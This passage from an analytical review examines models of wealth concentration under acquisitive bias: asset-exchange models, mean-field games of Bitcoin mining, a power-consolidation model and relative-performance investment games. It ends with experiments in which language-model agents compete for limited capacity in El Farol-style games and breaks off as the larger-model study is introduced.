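One objection to these models is that their agents make no choices. Any risk-averse agent would refuse the tosses in the yard-sale model, since they add risk without raising its expected wealth. While B is the poorer agent, its wealth typically falls by about 2% per toss. The best reply is that the tosses stand for mistakes in trades that agents make for other reasons, such as needing food or computing time. But the model leaves out the benefits of those trades, so it cannot show when an agent would be better off trading less.

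Polk and Boghosian report that an extended version of the yard-sale model, which allows debt, matches the American wealth distribution between 1989 and 2016 with an average error of at most 0.16%. They also fitted it to 14 European countries and found all of them close to the condensation threshold. But Krusell and Smith came close to the American figures with a model based on small differences in patience, so a good fit alone does not establish which mechanism is responsible. Wagner argues that asset-exchange models still lack solid empirical support because data on individual transactions are scarce.

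*Evolution of the distribution of wealth in an economic environment driven by local Nash equilibria* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2013) adds choice to the model. Each agent has a cost function that depends on the differences between its wealth and that of its trading partners. It adjusts its wealth in the direction that lowers this cost fastest, assuming the others' wealth stays fixed. Random returns also change its wealth. Agents trade mainly with others in a similar position, such as the same region or social class, and this trade is much faster than movement between positions. Each group of similarly placed agents therefore reaches its own equilibrium, which Degond and colleagues prove is a Nash equilibrium of a mean-field game.

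If the cost is proportional to the square of the difference in wealth, the equilibrium is the distribution that Bouchaud and Mézard found. The tail exponent is 1 + κ/d, where κ is now the rate of trade and d is the strength of the random returns. A Pareto tail can therefore arise when agents pursue an objective.

This answers only part of the objection. The cost in the game includes a term for the random returns, and the equilibrium condition is equivalent to requiring that the distribution stay constant. The agents also don't plan ahead, unlike the savers in the Aiyagari–Bewley–Huggett economy. Most importantly, the quadratic cost draws every agent towards average wealth, which is the opposite of an acquisitive bias. Degond and colleagues explain that this does not represent a wish to share, because the model tracks only money and not the goods that agents receive for it. They leave open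 whether other cost functions could produce several equilibria.

The sequel, *Evolution of wealth in a nonconservative economy driven by local Nash equilibria* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2014), lets total wealth change and has agents trade with the market as a whole. The agents are cautious and trade less when wealth varies more across the market, which weakens the pull towards the average when inequality is high. But the rate of trade never drops below a minimum, d, which keeps the tail exponent at 2 or above, well above the value at which condensation occurs.

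### When a desire becomes an advantage

The parameter ζ is the richer party's advantage in the outcome of a trade, not a measure of how much an agent wants to win. An agent that badly wants to win a fair toss still wins half the time. If the desire only makes it trade more often, its expected wealth stays the same, but when it is the poorer party, its wealth typically falls faster.

A desire can produce a positive ζ if acting on it improves an agent's odds and richer agents can do more of it. Suppose that every agent spends a fraction b of its wealth per unit of time on better information about prices, purely because it likes to acquire, and that the coin is biased towards the agent that spends more, in proportion to the difference in spending. The average of s is then kb√Δt(w − x), where k measures how effective the spending is. This is the smooth bias with ζ = kb. The spending doesn't directly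 change the agents' relative wealth, because they all spend the same fraction. But once b exceeds τ/k, wealth condenses, and one agent ends up with a finite share of the total even though all agents have the same small desire to acquire.

If the odds depended instead on the ratio of the two agents' spending, the bigger spender's advantage would level off as the gap grew. An agent that outspent its opponent a thousand to one would have hardly better odds than one that outspent it a hundred to one. Any positive rate of redistribution would then prevent condensation in a large population.

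## Bitcoin miners and other contests for a fixed prize

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess at the solution to a puzzle. Whoever finds it first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives newly issued coins. Guessing is the only known method, so a miner's chance of winning the next reward equals its share of all the computing power in use. The system adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that miners earn a reward every ten minutes on average. If all miners double their computing power, they therefore pay twice as much for electricity but collect the same number of coins.

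### The mining game

Li, Reppen and Sircar (2019), in *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining*, study M + 1 miners who differ only in wealth. A miner with wealth Xₜ chooses its computing power αₜ at every moment, and its wealth follows

dXₜ = −cαₜ dt + p dNₜ,

where c is the cost of running one unit of power, p is the value of a reward, and Nₜ counts the rewards that the miner has won. It wins them at the rate

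λₜ = αₜ / (D(αₜ + Mᾱₜ)),

where ᾱₜ is the average power of all miners and D is the average time between rewards. (The paper calls D an intensity, but the formula treats it as a time.) The miner maximises the expected utility of its wealth at a fixed final date.

The first step of the mean-field loop takes the path of ᾱ as given. One more unit of power costs c and raises the miner's reward rate by Mᾱ/(D(α + Mᾱ)²). The miner adds power until the cost and the benefit balance, which happens at

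α = √(Mᾱ V / (cD)) − Mᾱ,

or it stops mining if this is negative. V is what the next reward is worth to the miner in money, meaning the gain in expected utility from receiving p divided by the marginal utility of wealth. A miner's wealth affects its choice only through V.

The second step works out the density m(t, x) of miners with wealth x at time t. In equilibrium, the average power that miners expect is the average that they produce:

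ᾱₜ = ∫ α(t, x) m(t, x) dx.

### Two kinds of utility

Li and colleagues first let miners borrow freely without interest and give them exponential utility, U(x) = −e^(−γx)/γ. Under this utility, a miner's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how rich it is. V equals (1 − e^(−γp))/γ for everyone, so all miners choose the same power,

α = M/(M + 1)² · V/(cD),

and each wins a fraction 1/(M + 1) of the rewards. The rich gain no lead in odds. If the miners care little about risk, V is close to p, and together they spend a fraction M/(M + 1) of the reward on electricity. With M = 1,000, that is 99.9%.

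Luck still makes the miners unequal. Suppose average wealth is 90 with a standard deviation of 5, and about 12,900 rewards worth 3 each arrive over the whole period. Each of the 1,001 miners wins about 13 rewards on average. By the end, the standard deviation of wealth has risen to about 12, and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0.03 to 0.07.

In the second version, miners must stop when their wealth reaches zero, and they have power utility, U(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), which makes richer miners less averse to a gamble of a given size. This version has no explicit solution, so Li and colleagues solve it numerically, with γ = 0.8 and the other values as above. Because M is large, the plain loop tends to overshoot, so they move their guess for ᾱ only a thousandth of the way to the new value on each pass.

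Richer miners now buy more power and earn more. Miners with wealth below about 80 do not mine at all, although they could easily afford to. Over the period, most miners lose wealth and form a spike at the lower end of the distribution, while a minority grows richer. The proportion of miners with wealth above 100 rises from about 2% to 18%, and their share of expected profits rises from 4% to 41%.

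These figures overstate how much the rich pull ahead. Miners above 100 have an advantage in profits, each earning about twice the average at the start and 2.3 times the average at the end. Because this multiple changes little, most of the rise from 4% to 41% comes from the larger number of miners above 100. That growth in number is not evidence of an advantage, since with exponential utility, luck alone would lift about 21% of the miners above 100.

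### The assumption behind the concentration

The two versions differ in both the utility function and the borrowing limit, so comparing them does not show which one matters. Few miners come near the limit. Even a miner that starts with 90, spends at the average rate and never wins still has about 52 at the end. This casts doubt on Li and colleagues' view that poorer miners' fear of ruin explains the result.

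A calculation at the final date, when V depends only on the utility function, separates the two. It uses the formulas above and the starting distribution of wealth, but not the borrowing limit.

| Miner's wealth | Value to the miner of a reward of 3 | Power relative to the average miner |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.950 | 0 |
| 80 | 2.956 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 2.961 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.965 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 2.968 | 2.2 |

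In the calculation, the cutoff for mining is a wealth of 78, and miners with wealth above 100 earn about 4% of the profits, close to the numerical results. The concentration therefore comes from risk aversion that falls with wealth. The differences in V are tiny, but competition has already pushed total spending to about 2.958 per reward, which leaves profit margins so thin that a miner that values the reward 0.1% more buys 65% more power.

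An approximation shows what determines the size of this effect. If w is average wealth and a reward is small compared with it, a miner with wealth x buys

α/ᾱ ≈ 1 + (Mγp/4)(1/w − 1/x)

times the average power. A larger reward p increases the lead of the rich because it makes mining a bigger gamble. Li and colleagues find the same in their simulations, where a higher Bitcoin price makes poorer miners lose money faster and leaves more miners at the top.

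They also find that wealth is less concentrated when there are more competitors. With M = 10,000 instead of 1,000, fewer miners have wealth above 100 after a third of the period. Although the formula implies that the advantage of the rich grows with M, the same rewards are now split among ten times as many miners, so everyone's wealth changes more slowly. The wealth a miner needs to take part also rises, from about 75 to about 90, which was the average at the start.

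In practice, miners can avoid most of the risk by joining pools, which combine their members' computing power and divide the rewards in proportion to it. If a miner received a hundredth of the reward a hundred times as often, p in the formula would be a hundred times smaller, and the lead of a miner with a wealth of 100 would shrink from 67% to 0.7%. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of Bitcoin transactions that found rich accounts grew faster than poor ones, but because pools are so common, risk aversion is unlikely to be the main reason.

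### Miners with cheaper electricity

Cost differences do not disappear when miners pool. Li and colleagues add one miner that pays only a fraction k of what the others pay per unit of power. It is indifferent to risk, has no budget limit, and is large enough to affect everybody else's odds. (Games with one large player have a theory of their own.)

If the ordinary miners are also nearly indifferent to risk, the low-cost miner takes a share of about 1 − k of all computing power, so a 10% cost advantage yields about 10% of the power. The ordinary miners compete until a unit of power earns about c, which just covers their costs. When the low-cost miner holds a share s, adding one more unit raises its revenue by only (1 − s)c, because the extra unit lowers the revenue of the units it already has. It stops adding units when this gain equals its own unit cost, kc, which happens when s is about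 1 − k.

The numerical solution with power utility gives similar shares. As k falls from 1 to 0.65, the low-cost miner's share of computing power rises from about 1% to 35%. Its share of profits is much larger (86% at k = 0.75 and 93% at k = 0.65) because the other miners barely cover their costs. Even at k = 1, it has about ten times the computing power of an average miner because it is risk-neutral.

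Li and colleagues cite Bitmain, a company with access to cheap electricity, as a real example. Its two pools had about 33% of Bitcoin's computing power in June 2019, though much of that belonged to other members of the pools. Bitmain's own machines accounted for about 4.5% in October 2018. Under the formula, a cost advantage of 4.5% would produce that share.

A single low-cost miner holds back because its expansion hurts its own revenue. A large number of small ones would not. Bertucci, Bertucci and colleagues (2020), in *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining*, assume that all miners are small, indifferent to risk and fully diversified, so that 1% of the power always earns 1% of the rewards. Miners buy machines at a rate proportional to the value U of one machine, and technical progress makes existing machines obsolete at rate δ. Total power K, adjusted for this progress, follows

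dK/dt = hU − δK,

where h measures how easily miners can get hardware. More power means less revenue for each machine, so the game has the kind of monotone structure that makes learning settle in other mean-field games. Bertucci and colleagues prove that K converges to a single steady state from any starting point.

They then divide the miners into two populations with different electricity prices. If the gap is small, both keep mining. If it is large enough, only those with cheap electricity remain. Their steady-state equations imply that the critical price R satisfies, to a close approximation,

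R(R − c) = δ(r + δ)/h,

where c is the cheaper group's cost and r is the discount rate. A group whose cost is above R drops out. With the values that Bertucci and colleagues use for illustration (r = 5%, δ = 20%, c = 0.02 and h = 1), R is almost 12 times c, so scarce hardware protects even very inefficient miners. If hardware were a thousand times easier to get, costs 11% above c would be enough to exclude them. Without any such friction R equals c, and the smallest disadvantage is fatal, as it is for the less patient households in Becker's economy.

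### A slight bias towards mining

An acquisitive bias would make a miner buy a little more power than an unbiased miner with the same wealth. Neither mining model includes such a bias, but its effects can be worked out from their equations. Suppose a biased miner buys 1% more than the calculated optimum. If all miners do this, the extra 1% cancels out of the reward rate and nobody's odds change. The group's share of the world's resources falls, because the miners pay outsiders more for electricity while competing for the same fixed prize. When 1,001 nearly risk-neutral miners spend 99.9% of the reward, a shared bias of just over 0.1% makes mining unprofitable on average. In the version with power utility, the threshold is about 1.4%. If only one miner buys the extra 1%, its odds rise from about 0.1% to 0.101%.

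The bias has a much greater effect if it changes how much a miner values the reward. A miner who values each reward 1% above its money value behaves like one whose costs are 1% lower. The table shows the equilibrium for 1,001 risk-neutral miners with equal costs, some of whom have this bias. It was calculated for this report using the same proportional contest.

| Miners with a 1% bias | Their combined share of power | Electricity cost as a share of all rewards |
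|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 99.90% |
| 10 | 11% | 99.91% |
| 50 | 52% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.999% |
| All 1,001 | 100% | 100.9% |

A single biased miner has 11 times the power of an average miner. Its extra spending pays off only because the others cut theirs by about 1% in response, and it earns almost 11 times what it would have earned without the bias. With 100 biased miners, the unbiased majority has almost stopped mining, but each biased miner makes only about a tenth of its original profit. With more than 101 biased miners, the unbiased miners stop entirely.

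No miner in the table holds more than about 1.1% of the computing power. But with 100 biased miners, a tenth of the population wins nearly all the rewards, and the Gini coefficient of computing power is 0.89.

### Power that lasts from one contest to the next

Miners buy their chances afresh at every moment. When the means of winning can accumulate, an early lead might become permanent. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models this with N family lines, or lineages, that compete in every period for a prize worth 1. Power here means anything durable that helps a lineage win, such as lobbying capacity, connections or weapons. A lineage with power xᵢ wins with probability

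Hᵢ = e^(Bxᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Bxⱼ).

This is the softmax formula, used here to model who wins instead of what an agent chooses, and B measures how strongly power affects the outcome. The odds depend on differences in power, so a lineage with no power still has a small chance of winning.

Papazyan makes four further assumptions that matter for the result:

- Power wears off at a constant rate δ unless its owner maintains it.
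- Each additional unit of investment costs more than the one before, and powerful lineages may have lower costs but need not.
- Each player lives for one period, cares only about that period's prize and costs, and leaves its power to a successor.
- Power cannot exceed a ceiling, which Papazyan later removes.

One more unit of power raises a lineage's chance of winning by BHᵢ(1 − Hᵢ). This gain is largest when Hᵢ is one half, so two evenly matched rivals drive each other to invest, while a lineage that is far behind stops investing. Papazyan proves that an arrangement is stable only if all lineages are at the ceiling, none has any power, a few are at the ceiling and the rest have nothing, or a single dictator holds all the power.

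The main theorem concerns equality at the ceiling, where each lineage wins with probability 1/N and an extra unit of power is worth B(N − 1)/N². This value shrinks as N grows and eventually no longer covers the cost of maintaining that unit. In one of Papazyan's examples, B is 4 and the marginal cost of maintaining power at the ceiling is 0.3, so equality survives with 12 lineages but not with 13. If the ceiling is then raised without limit, dictatorships and small oligarchies remain stable in populations of any size. The paper's formula would allow oligarchies of up to 26 members in this example, but its own stability condition allows only 12. Papazyan concludes that today's oligarchic trends arise from ordinary incentives and will not correct themselves.

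The theorem shows that oligarchy needs no special cost advantage and can last once it exists. It doesn't show that large societies must become oligarchies, because a state in which nobody has power is also stable in large populations. A dictatorship meets Papazyan's definition of stability only if the first unit of power has a positive cost, since otherwise the powerless would start to invest. But with that cost, the first unit also isn't worth investing in when everyone in a large society is powerless, because its benefit would be only about B/N.

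The outcome a society reaches depends on its starting point. Suppose a society has 100 lineages, the costs from the same example and a ceiling of 1. If one lineage starts at 1 and the others at 0.9, all of them fall to zero under Papazyan's equations. If the others start at 0.7, the leader becomes a dictator. With more than 614 lineages and the same ceiling, even dictatorship is unstable because the many weak rivals together leave the dictator too small a chance of winning to justify the cost, so equality without power is the only stable outcome.

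The result also depends on short-sighted players and a fixed prize. Papazyan acknowledges that if players are patient enough, equality at the ceiling becomes the only stable arrangement. In an extension where the prize grows with the population, equality at the ceiling can survive at any population size if the prize grows fast enough. Growth in proportion to N is sufficient if the prize per lineage is large enough, above about 0.075 in the example. Papazyan has not fitted the model to data, so its link to current political trends is a conjecture.

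A slight acquisitive bias changes little here. If every lineage gets an extra benefit of 0.01 from each unit of power it holds, equality at the ceiling still breaks down at 13 lineages. In a society of 100 equals, an extra unit of power is worth about 0.05 to each lineage instead of 0.04, but maintaining it takes at least 0.3, so they all still let their power run down. A shared bias of 0.3 or more would keep every lineage at the ceiling whatever the population size, using resources to maintain power that leaves each with the same chance of winning as before.

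## Investors who want to beat the average

Miners, like Papazyan's lineages, compete by putting more effort into winning a prize. Investors can compete by taking more risk instead. Fund managers have a reason to do this, since clients tend to move their money to funds that outperform others. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean Field and N-Agent Games for Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria*, model such investors with a mean-field game that has an exact solution. The investors' acquisitive bias is a wish to beat others, and its parameter is the weight θ that an investor puts on the population's average wealth.

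### The game and its multiplier

Each investor divides its wealth between a bond that pays no interest and a stock, and cares about its wealth at a fixed date T. In the simplest case, everyone trades the same stock, with expected return μ and volatility σ (the standard deviation of its yearly return). An investor that holds an amount p in the stock has wealth X that follows

dXₜ = p(μ dt + σ dBₜ),

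where B is a continuous random walk that moves the stock for everybody, a form of common noise. The investor maximises

E[ −exp(−(X_T − θX̄_T)/δ) ],

where X̄ is average wealth. The term X − θX̄ equals (1 − θ)X + θ(X − X̄), so an investor with θ = 0 cares only about its own wealth, and one with θ = 1 cares only about its lead over the average. The parameter δ is risk tolerance. To an investor with δ = 80 and no rivals, a coin toss for 20 units is as bad as a sure loss of about 2.5.

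Suppose the others hold p̄ in the stock on average. When the stock rises by 1%, the investor's wealth rises by 1% of p, but the benchmark θX̄ also rises, by 1% of θp̄. Only the difference p − θp̄ affects what the investor cares about. It therefore sets this difference to δμ/σ², which is the whole position that an investor without rivals would choose:

p = δμ/σ² + θp̄.

If all investors are identical, p equals p̄ in equilibrium, and

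p = (1/(1 − θ)) · δμ/σ².

The table applies the formula to investors with δ = 80 and a stock with μ = 5% and σ = 20%, so the ordinary position is 100. The last two columns assume that all investors have the same θ. The final column gives the sure yearly gain that an investor who doesn't care how its rivals do would consider equally good.

| θ | Position of a lone competitive investor | Position if all are competitive | Standard deviation of yearly gain | Equivalent sure gain per year |
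|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 105 | 105.3 | 21 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 1,000 | 200 | −200 |

The difference between the two position columns comes from the mean-field loop. At θ = 0.9, an investor whose rivals each hold 100 wants to hold 190. If everyone holds 190, each wants 271, then 344, and so on. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1,000, where positions settle, so getting within 1% takes 43 rounds. The multiplier 1/(1 − θ) has the same form as 1/(1 − BJ) in the softmax model, and it also stays close to 1 when the feedback is weak. A bias of 0.05 raises positions by about 5%, and nearly all of that increase would occur even if nobody else were competitive.

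No equilibrium with constant positions exists when the average θ is 1, because everybody then wants to hold 100 more than the average, which is impossible. When the average θ is below 1, there is exactly one such equilibrium, although Lacker and Zariphopoulou leave open whether there are others in which positions change with wealth. The formula for a single stock is the same for any number of investors, so the mean-field solution in that case is exact even in a small population.

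At θ = 0.5, the extra risk cancels the benefit of investing for someone who cares only about absolute wealth. But the investors are no worse off by their own standard. If they start with equal wealth, their wealth stays equal, and X − θX̄ becomes (1 − θ)X. Doubling the position at θ = 0.5 therefore gives (1 − θ)X the same risk that they would choose without rivals. A planner who shared their objective would pick the same position, unlike in the pool game, where competition made the agents worse off by their own standard.

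### Why more risk need not concentrate wealth

Identical investors who hold the same stock gain and lose the same amounts. If they start out equal, the Gini coefficient stays at zero whatever θ is. If they start out unequal, the gaps between them stay constant in money, because under exponential utility rich and poor investors hold the same amount of stock. No investor overtakes another, but the bias makes the coefficient more volatile. Suppose average wealth is 1,000 and the Gini coefficient is 0.30. At θ = 0.9, a 20% rise in the stock gives everybody 200 units and lowers the coefficient to 0.25, while a 20% fall raises it to 0.375. Without the bias, the rise would lower it only to 0.294 and the fall would raise it only to 0.306.

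The group's share of all resources also becomes more volatile. If it starts at 10% and outsiders' wealth stays constant, the 20% rise takes it to 11.8% and the fall takes it to 8.2%. The group gains on average because the stock's expected return is positive and doesn't depend on how much the investors buy.

This last assumption is doubtful for a large population. Suppose instead that the supply of stock is fixed at 100 units of value per investor, and that μ adjusts until investors want to hold that amount. Then μ is proportional to 1 − θ. A shared bias of 0.05 leaves every position at 100 but lowers the expected return from 5% to 4.75%, and a bias of 0.5 lowers it to 2.5%. The investors take the same risk for a smaller expected return, much as savers in Huggett's economy bid down the interest rate on a fixed supply of bonds.

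Investors may also specialise in different stocks. Lacker and Zariphopoulou give each stock a private source of risk with volatility ν alongside the common one. For otherwise identical investors, the equilibrium position becomes

p = δμ / ((1 − θ)σ² + ν²).

If all risk is private (σ = 0), θ disappears from the formula. The gains and losses of very many investors average out, so each investor can predict X̄ exactly. Subtracting a known amount from wealth multiplies exponential utility by a constant, which does not change the best choice. Luck still makes their wealth unequal. With ν = 20%, investors who start with 1,000 units each have a Gini coefficient of about 0.034 after ten years, whether or not they want to beat the average.

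The bias increases concentration only when both kinds of risk are present. Competitive investors hold more stock because of the common risk, and these larger positions magnify the effects of their private luck. Suppose each kind of risk accounts for half of the same total variance, and the market performs as expected. After ten years the Gini coefficient is 0.0240 at θ = 0, 0.0246 at θ = 0.05 and 0.042 at θ = 0.9. The bias can magnify the spread in money by at most a factor of 1/(1 − θ), so a slight bias adds little.

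### Investors who differ

Suppose all investors trade one stock but have different values of δ and θ. Lacker and Zariphopoulou show that each behaves like an ordinary investor with the effective risk tolerance

δ + θδ̄/(1 − θ̄),

where the bars denote averages over the population. If everyone has the same θ, competition adds the same amount to every position. Investors with risk tolerances of 40 and 120 in equal numbers would ordinarily hold 50 and 150 units. At θ = 0.5 they hold 150 and 250. The difference is still 100, so the gap in wealth between the cautious and the bold grows no faster than it would without the bias.

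Differences in θ do separate investors. If half the population has θ = 0.1 and the other half has θ = 0, and all have δ = 80, each competitive investor holds 110.5 units and each of the others holds 100. The competitive investors gain an extra 0.53 units a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so it takes 16 years for their expected lead to equal its standard deviation. They fall behind when the market falls. Their lead does not compound, because they don't buy more stock as they get richer. If everyone starts with 1,000 units, the competitive half can expect to own about 50.9% of the wealth after a century. In an economy where savings compound, slightly more patient investors would gain a much larger share over the same period.

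Competition can even reverse an investor's position. *Predictable Relative Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) studies a version in which investors trade in discrete periods and update their preferences as the market changes. In the mean-field game, competition again increases investment when all stocks have positive expected excess returns. But in a game between two investors with correlated stocks, one may bet against a stock that is expected to rise if the rival's stock is expected to fall. The rival profits from falling prices, so the first investor can keep up by betting on them too.

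### When the direction depends on risk tolerance

Lacker and Zariphopoulou also solve the game for power utility, under which investors care about percentage gains and losses. Each now maximises the expected value of

(X_T X̄_T^(−θ))^(1 − 1/δ) / (1 − 1/δ),

where X̄ is the geometric mean of wealth and δ is a pure number. At δ = 1 the utility is logarithmic. With a single stock, identical investors put the fraction

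δ/(1 + θ(δ − 1)) · μ/σ²

of their wealth into it. The table shows by how much competition multiplies the ordinary position.

| θ | Exponential utility | Power utility, δ = 0.2 | Power utility, δ = 1 | Power utility, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.57 | 1 | 0.53 |

Whether investors buy more or less stock depends on how much they value an extra unit of wealth when the others are rich. The unit is more valuable then because the investor is further behind, but it also improves the investor's relative wealth by less. For cautious investors (δ below 1), the first effect is stronger, so they want more wealth when the market does well and buy more stock. The second effect is stronger for bold investors (δ above 1), who buy less, and the two effects cancel at δ = 1.

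As θ approaches 1, the fraction approaches μ/σ², which is what a logarithmic investor would choose, regardless of the investor's risk tolerance δ. Positions stay finite, so an equilibrium exists for every θ. When investors share the same θ, competition also makes those with different risk tolerances invest more alike. Suppose half have δ = 0.5 and half have δ = 1.5, with μ = 2% and σ = 20%. Without competition, they put 25% and 75% of their wealth into the stock, and after a century, a market outcome one standard deviation from the median leaves one half 2.7 times as rich as the other. At θ = 0.5, the fractions are 37.5% and 62.5% and the ratio falls to 1.65, so competition reduces the concentration of wealth in this example.

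An investor that is much bolder and more competitive than the rest may take the opposite position. If δ and θ are unrelated across the population and average 2 and 0.2, an investor with δ = 4 and θ = 0.9 bets against the stock, although without rivals it would hold twice as much as the average investor. Lacker and Zariphopoulou explain that such an investor tries to get ahead when prices fall because it would struggle to outdo heavily invested rivals when prices rise.

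### Consumption, crashes and private signals

In the basic game, investors only accumulate wealth. Lacker and Soret (2019), in *Many-Player Games of Optimal Consumption and Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria*, also let them consume over time and compare their consumption and wealth with those of other investors. The investment rule for power utility does not change. Consumption depends on θ in complicated ways, and some competitive investors consume a smaller fraction of their wealth as time passes, while others consume a larger fraction.

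The size of these effects depends heavily on the ratio of the stock's expected return to its volatility. In Lacker and Soret's plots, this ratio is 5. If investors give consumption and final wealth equal weight, the rate of consumption can fall only if the ratio is above about 2.8. At a return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the ratio is 0.25, and the effect of θ is small. An investor with δ = 0.2 and a horizon of 50 years initially consumes 2.2% of its wealth a year, and a shared θ of 0.5 raises this to 2.3%.

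Bo, Wang and Yu (2021), in *Mean Field Game of Optimal Relative Investment with Jump Risk*, add crashes that wipe out an investor's entire stock holding. With finitely many investors, a crash in one stock makes crashes in the others more likely. In the mean-field limit, no single crash affects the other stocks, and the crash rate follows a predictable path. They find that more competitive populations invest less, but they consider only investors with δ above 1, for whom this is true even without crashes.

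Crashes weaken the effect of competition in an example based on their equilibrium equation. With their illustrative values for volatility (30% private and 20% common) and risk tolerance (δ = 1.67), and an expected excess return of 5%, competition at θ = 0.5 lowers the fraction invested from 64% to 58%, a 9% reduction. If each stock also crashes once in 50 years on average, with the expected return unchanged, competition lowers the fraction from 51% to 47%, a 7% reduction. Because these crashes strike investors separately, they also create inequality, and competitive investors limit it slightly by holding smaller positions.

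*Mean field and N-agent games for optimal relative consumption-investment with jump risk* (2026) combines consumption, crashes and common noise in one game. *How much should we care about what others know?* (2025) introduces private signals about price jumps. Having such a signal is more like having better odds than wanting to win, so signals could separate investors even if they all have the same θ.

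*On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information* (2026) points out that investors in all earlier mean-field games of this kind respond only to the average of their peers' wealth, either ordinary or geometric. An investor that wanted to be the richest, rather than to beat the average, would have reason to seek private risk, the kind that makes investors unequal, because gains that everyone shares would not improve its rank.

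## Language-model agents competing for limited capacity

The miners and investors in the models above follow decision rules that a modeller derived. In 2026, several research groups instead let language models make the decisions in small contests for a shared resource. Two of these experiments use a game that economists and physicists have studied for about thirty years.

### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the El Farol bar game in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that N people decide independently each week whether to go, and the bar is pleasant only if attendance stays below a threshold. They cannot talk to one another, so each has to predict attendance from past weeks. A prediction that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect the bar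 to be empty, they all go and fill it.

In the version for computing resources, N agents decide in each round whether to request one of C units. If at most C agents request a unit, each gets one. If more do, the system overloads and all who made a request lose. In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified Arthur's problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and those who choose the less popular option win.

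Players can learn to coordinate in games with limited capacity. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments from 1998 in which people decided whether to enter a market of limited size. The number of entrants came close to the efficient level, although individual choices remained hard to predict. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe Q-learners that play the El Farol game by softmax choice. With moderate noise, they coordinate perfectly if they value both past experience and future rewards. Most settle on a fixed preference, while one unlucky agent keeps switching, which benefits everyone except itself. Agents that start out identical can therefore end up with unequal winnings.

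### A small bias towards asking

Suppose the agents do not learn, and each asks with probability p, independently of the rest. The system overloads with probability

1 − Σₐ (N choose a) pᵃ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ,

where a runs from 0 to C. If p = C/N, expected demand equals capacity. With seven agents and two units, the chances that nobody, one agent or two agents ask are 9%, 27% and 32%, which leaves a 32% chance of overload. The table shows what happens when an acquisitive bias raises each agent's probability of asking by 0.05, from 0.286 to 0.336.

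| Agents | Units | Overload without bias | Overload with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 32% | 43% |
| 70 | 20 | 44% | 77% |
| 700 | 200 | 48% | 99.7% |
| 7,000 | 2,000 | 49% | practically 100% |

With seven agents, the bias adds only a third of a request per round, which is less than the random variation in demand. With 7,000 agents, it adds 350 requests per round, or about nine standard deviations of demand.

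This calculation assumes that agents keep asking at the higher rate however often they lose. Agents that respond to losses behave differently. The two El Farol experiments below pay an agent +1 for the right choice (asking when there is room, or holding back when there is not) and −1 for the wrong one. In a large population that overloads with probability q, asking earns 1 − 2q on average and holding back earns 2q − 1. If agents place an extra value b on asking, the two options are equally good when

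q = 1/2 + b/4.

A taste of b = 0.05 therefore raises overload only from 50% of rounds, the rate this payoff rule produces without any bias, to 51.25%. With 7,000 agents, average demand rises by about one request. Crowding limits a taste that agents weigh against their losses, as in the pool game, but it does not reduce a fixed habit of asking too often.

### Seven small models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for between one and six units. They ran on six small language models (one of them used twice) with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough for a device without an internet connection. In each round, the model reads a list of recent demand and predicts the next number. Johnson's code turns this prediction into a probability f that demand will stay within capacity, and the agent asks with probability

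d·f + (1 − d)(1 − f),

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. If the forecast gives only a 10% chance of room, the follower asks 10% of the time and its opposite 90% of the time.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

- At level 1, agents ask at random with probability C/N.
- At level 2, they have identical models and adjust their dispositions by trial and error.
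- At level 3, they have different models and always follow the forecast.
- At level 4, they have different models and adjust their dispositions.
- At level 5, they also form groups with agents of similar disposition.

The results for levels 1 and 2 can be calculated. For the others, Johnson ran 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at every capacity. When capacity covered fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the least overload. When it covered more than about 60% of them, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded, while random asking still did in 36% of rounds at C = 5. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, as they did with 11 and 15 agents.

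He attributes the crossover to group sizes. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a loner. A group whose members all act together overloads the system if it is larger than C, but the split also prevents all seven agents from asking at once. With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

Johnson's starting dispositions may explain much of the crossover without any groups. They are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so they average one half. If all seven models make the same forecast, expected demand is 3.5 requests whatever the forecast is. This exceeds a capacity of one or two units, while actual demand would rarely exceed six. Johnson reports that the crossover survives random starting dispositions, but uniformly random ones also average one half. By contrast, he matched the request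 rate of the random agents at level 1 to capacity, so their success under scarcity is weak evidence that sophistication itself causes overload.

At level 5 with a single unit, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. An agent that holds back during an overload also counts as a winner. Since there was room in only 8.5% of rounds, at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points came from holding back. Johnson concludes that some individuals profit from collective failure, but all seven agents together received at most 8.5 units per hundred rounds.

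Johnson also wrote the rule by which agents join and leave groups. He leaves open whether such agents would form groups on their own.

### Larger models

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in groups of three or four. They told the agents how many players and units there were and asked each to maximise its own payoff. Each of the 43 experiments lasted between 30 and 100 rounds.

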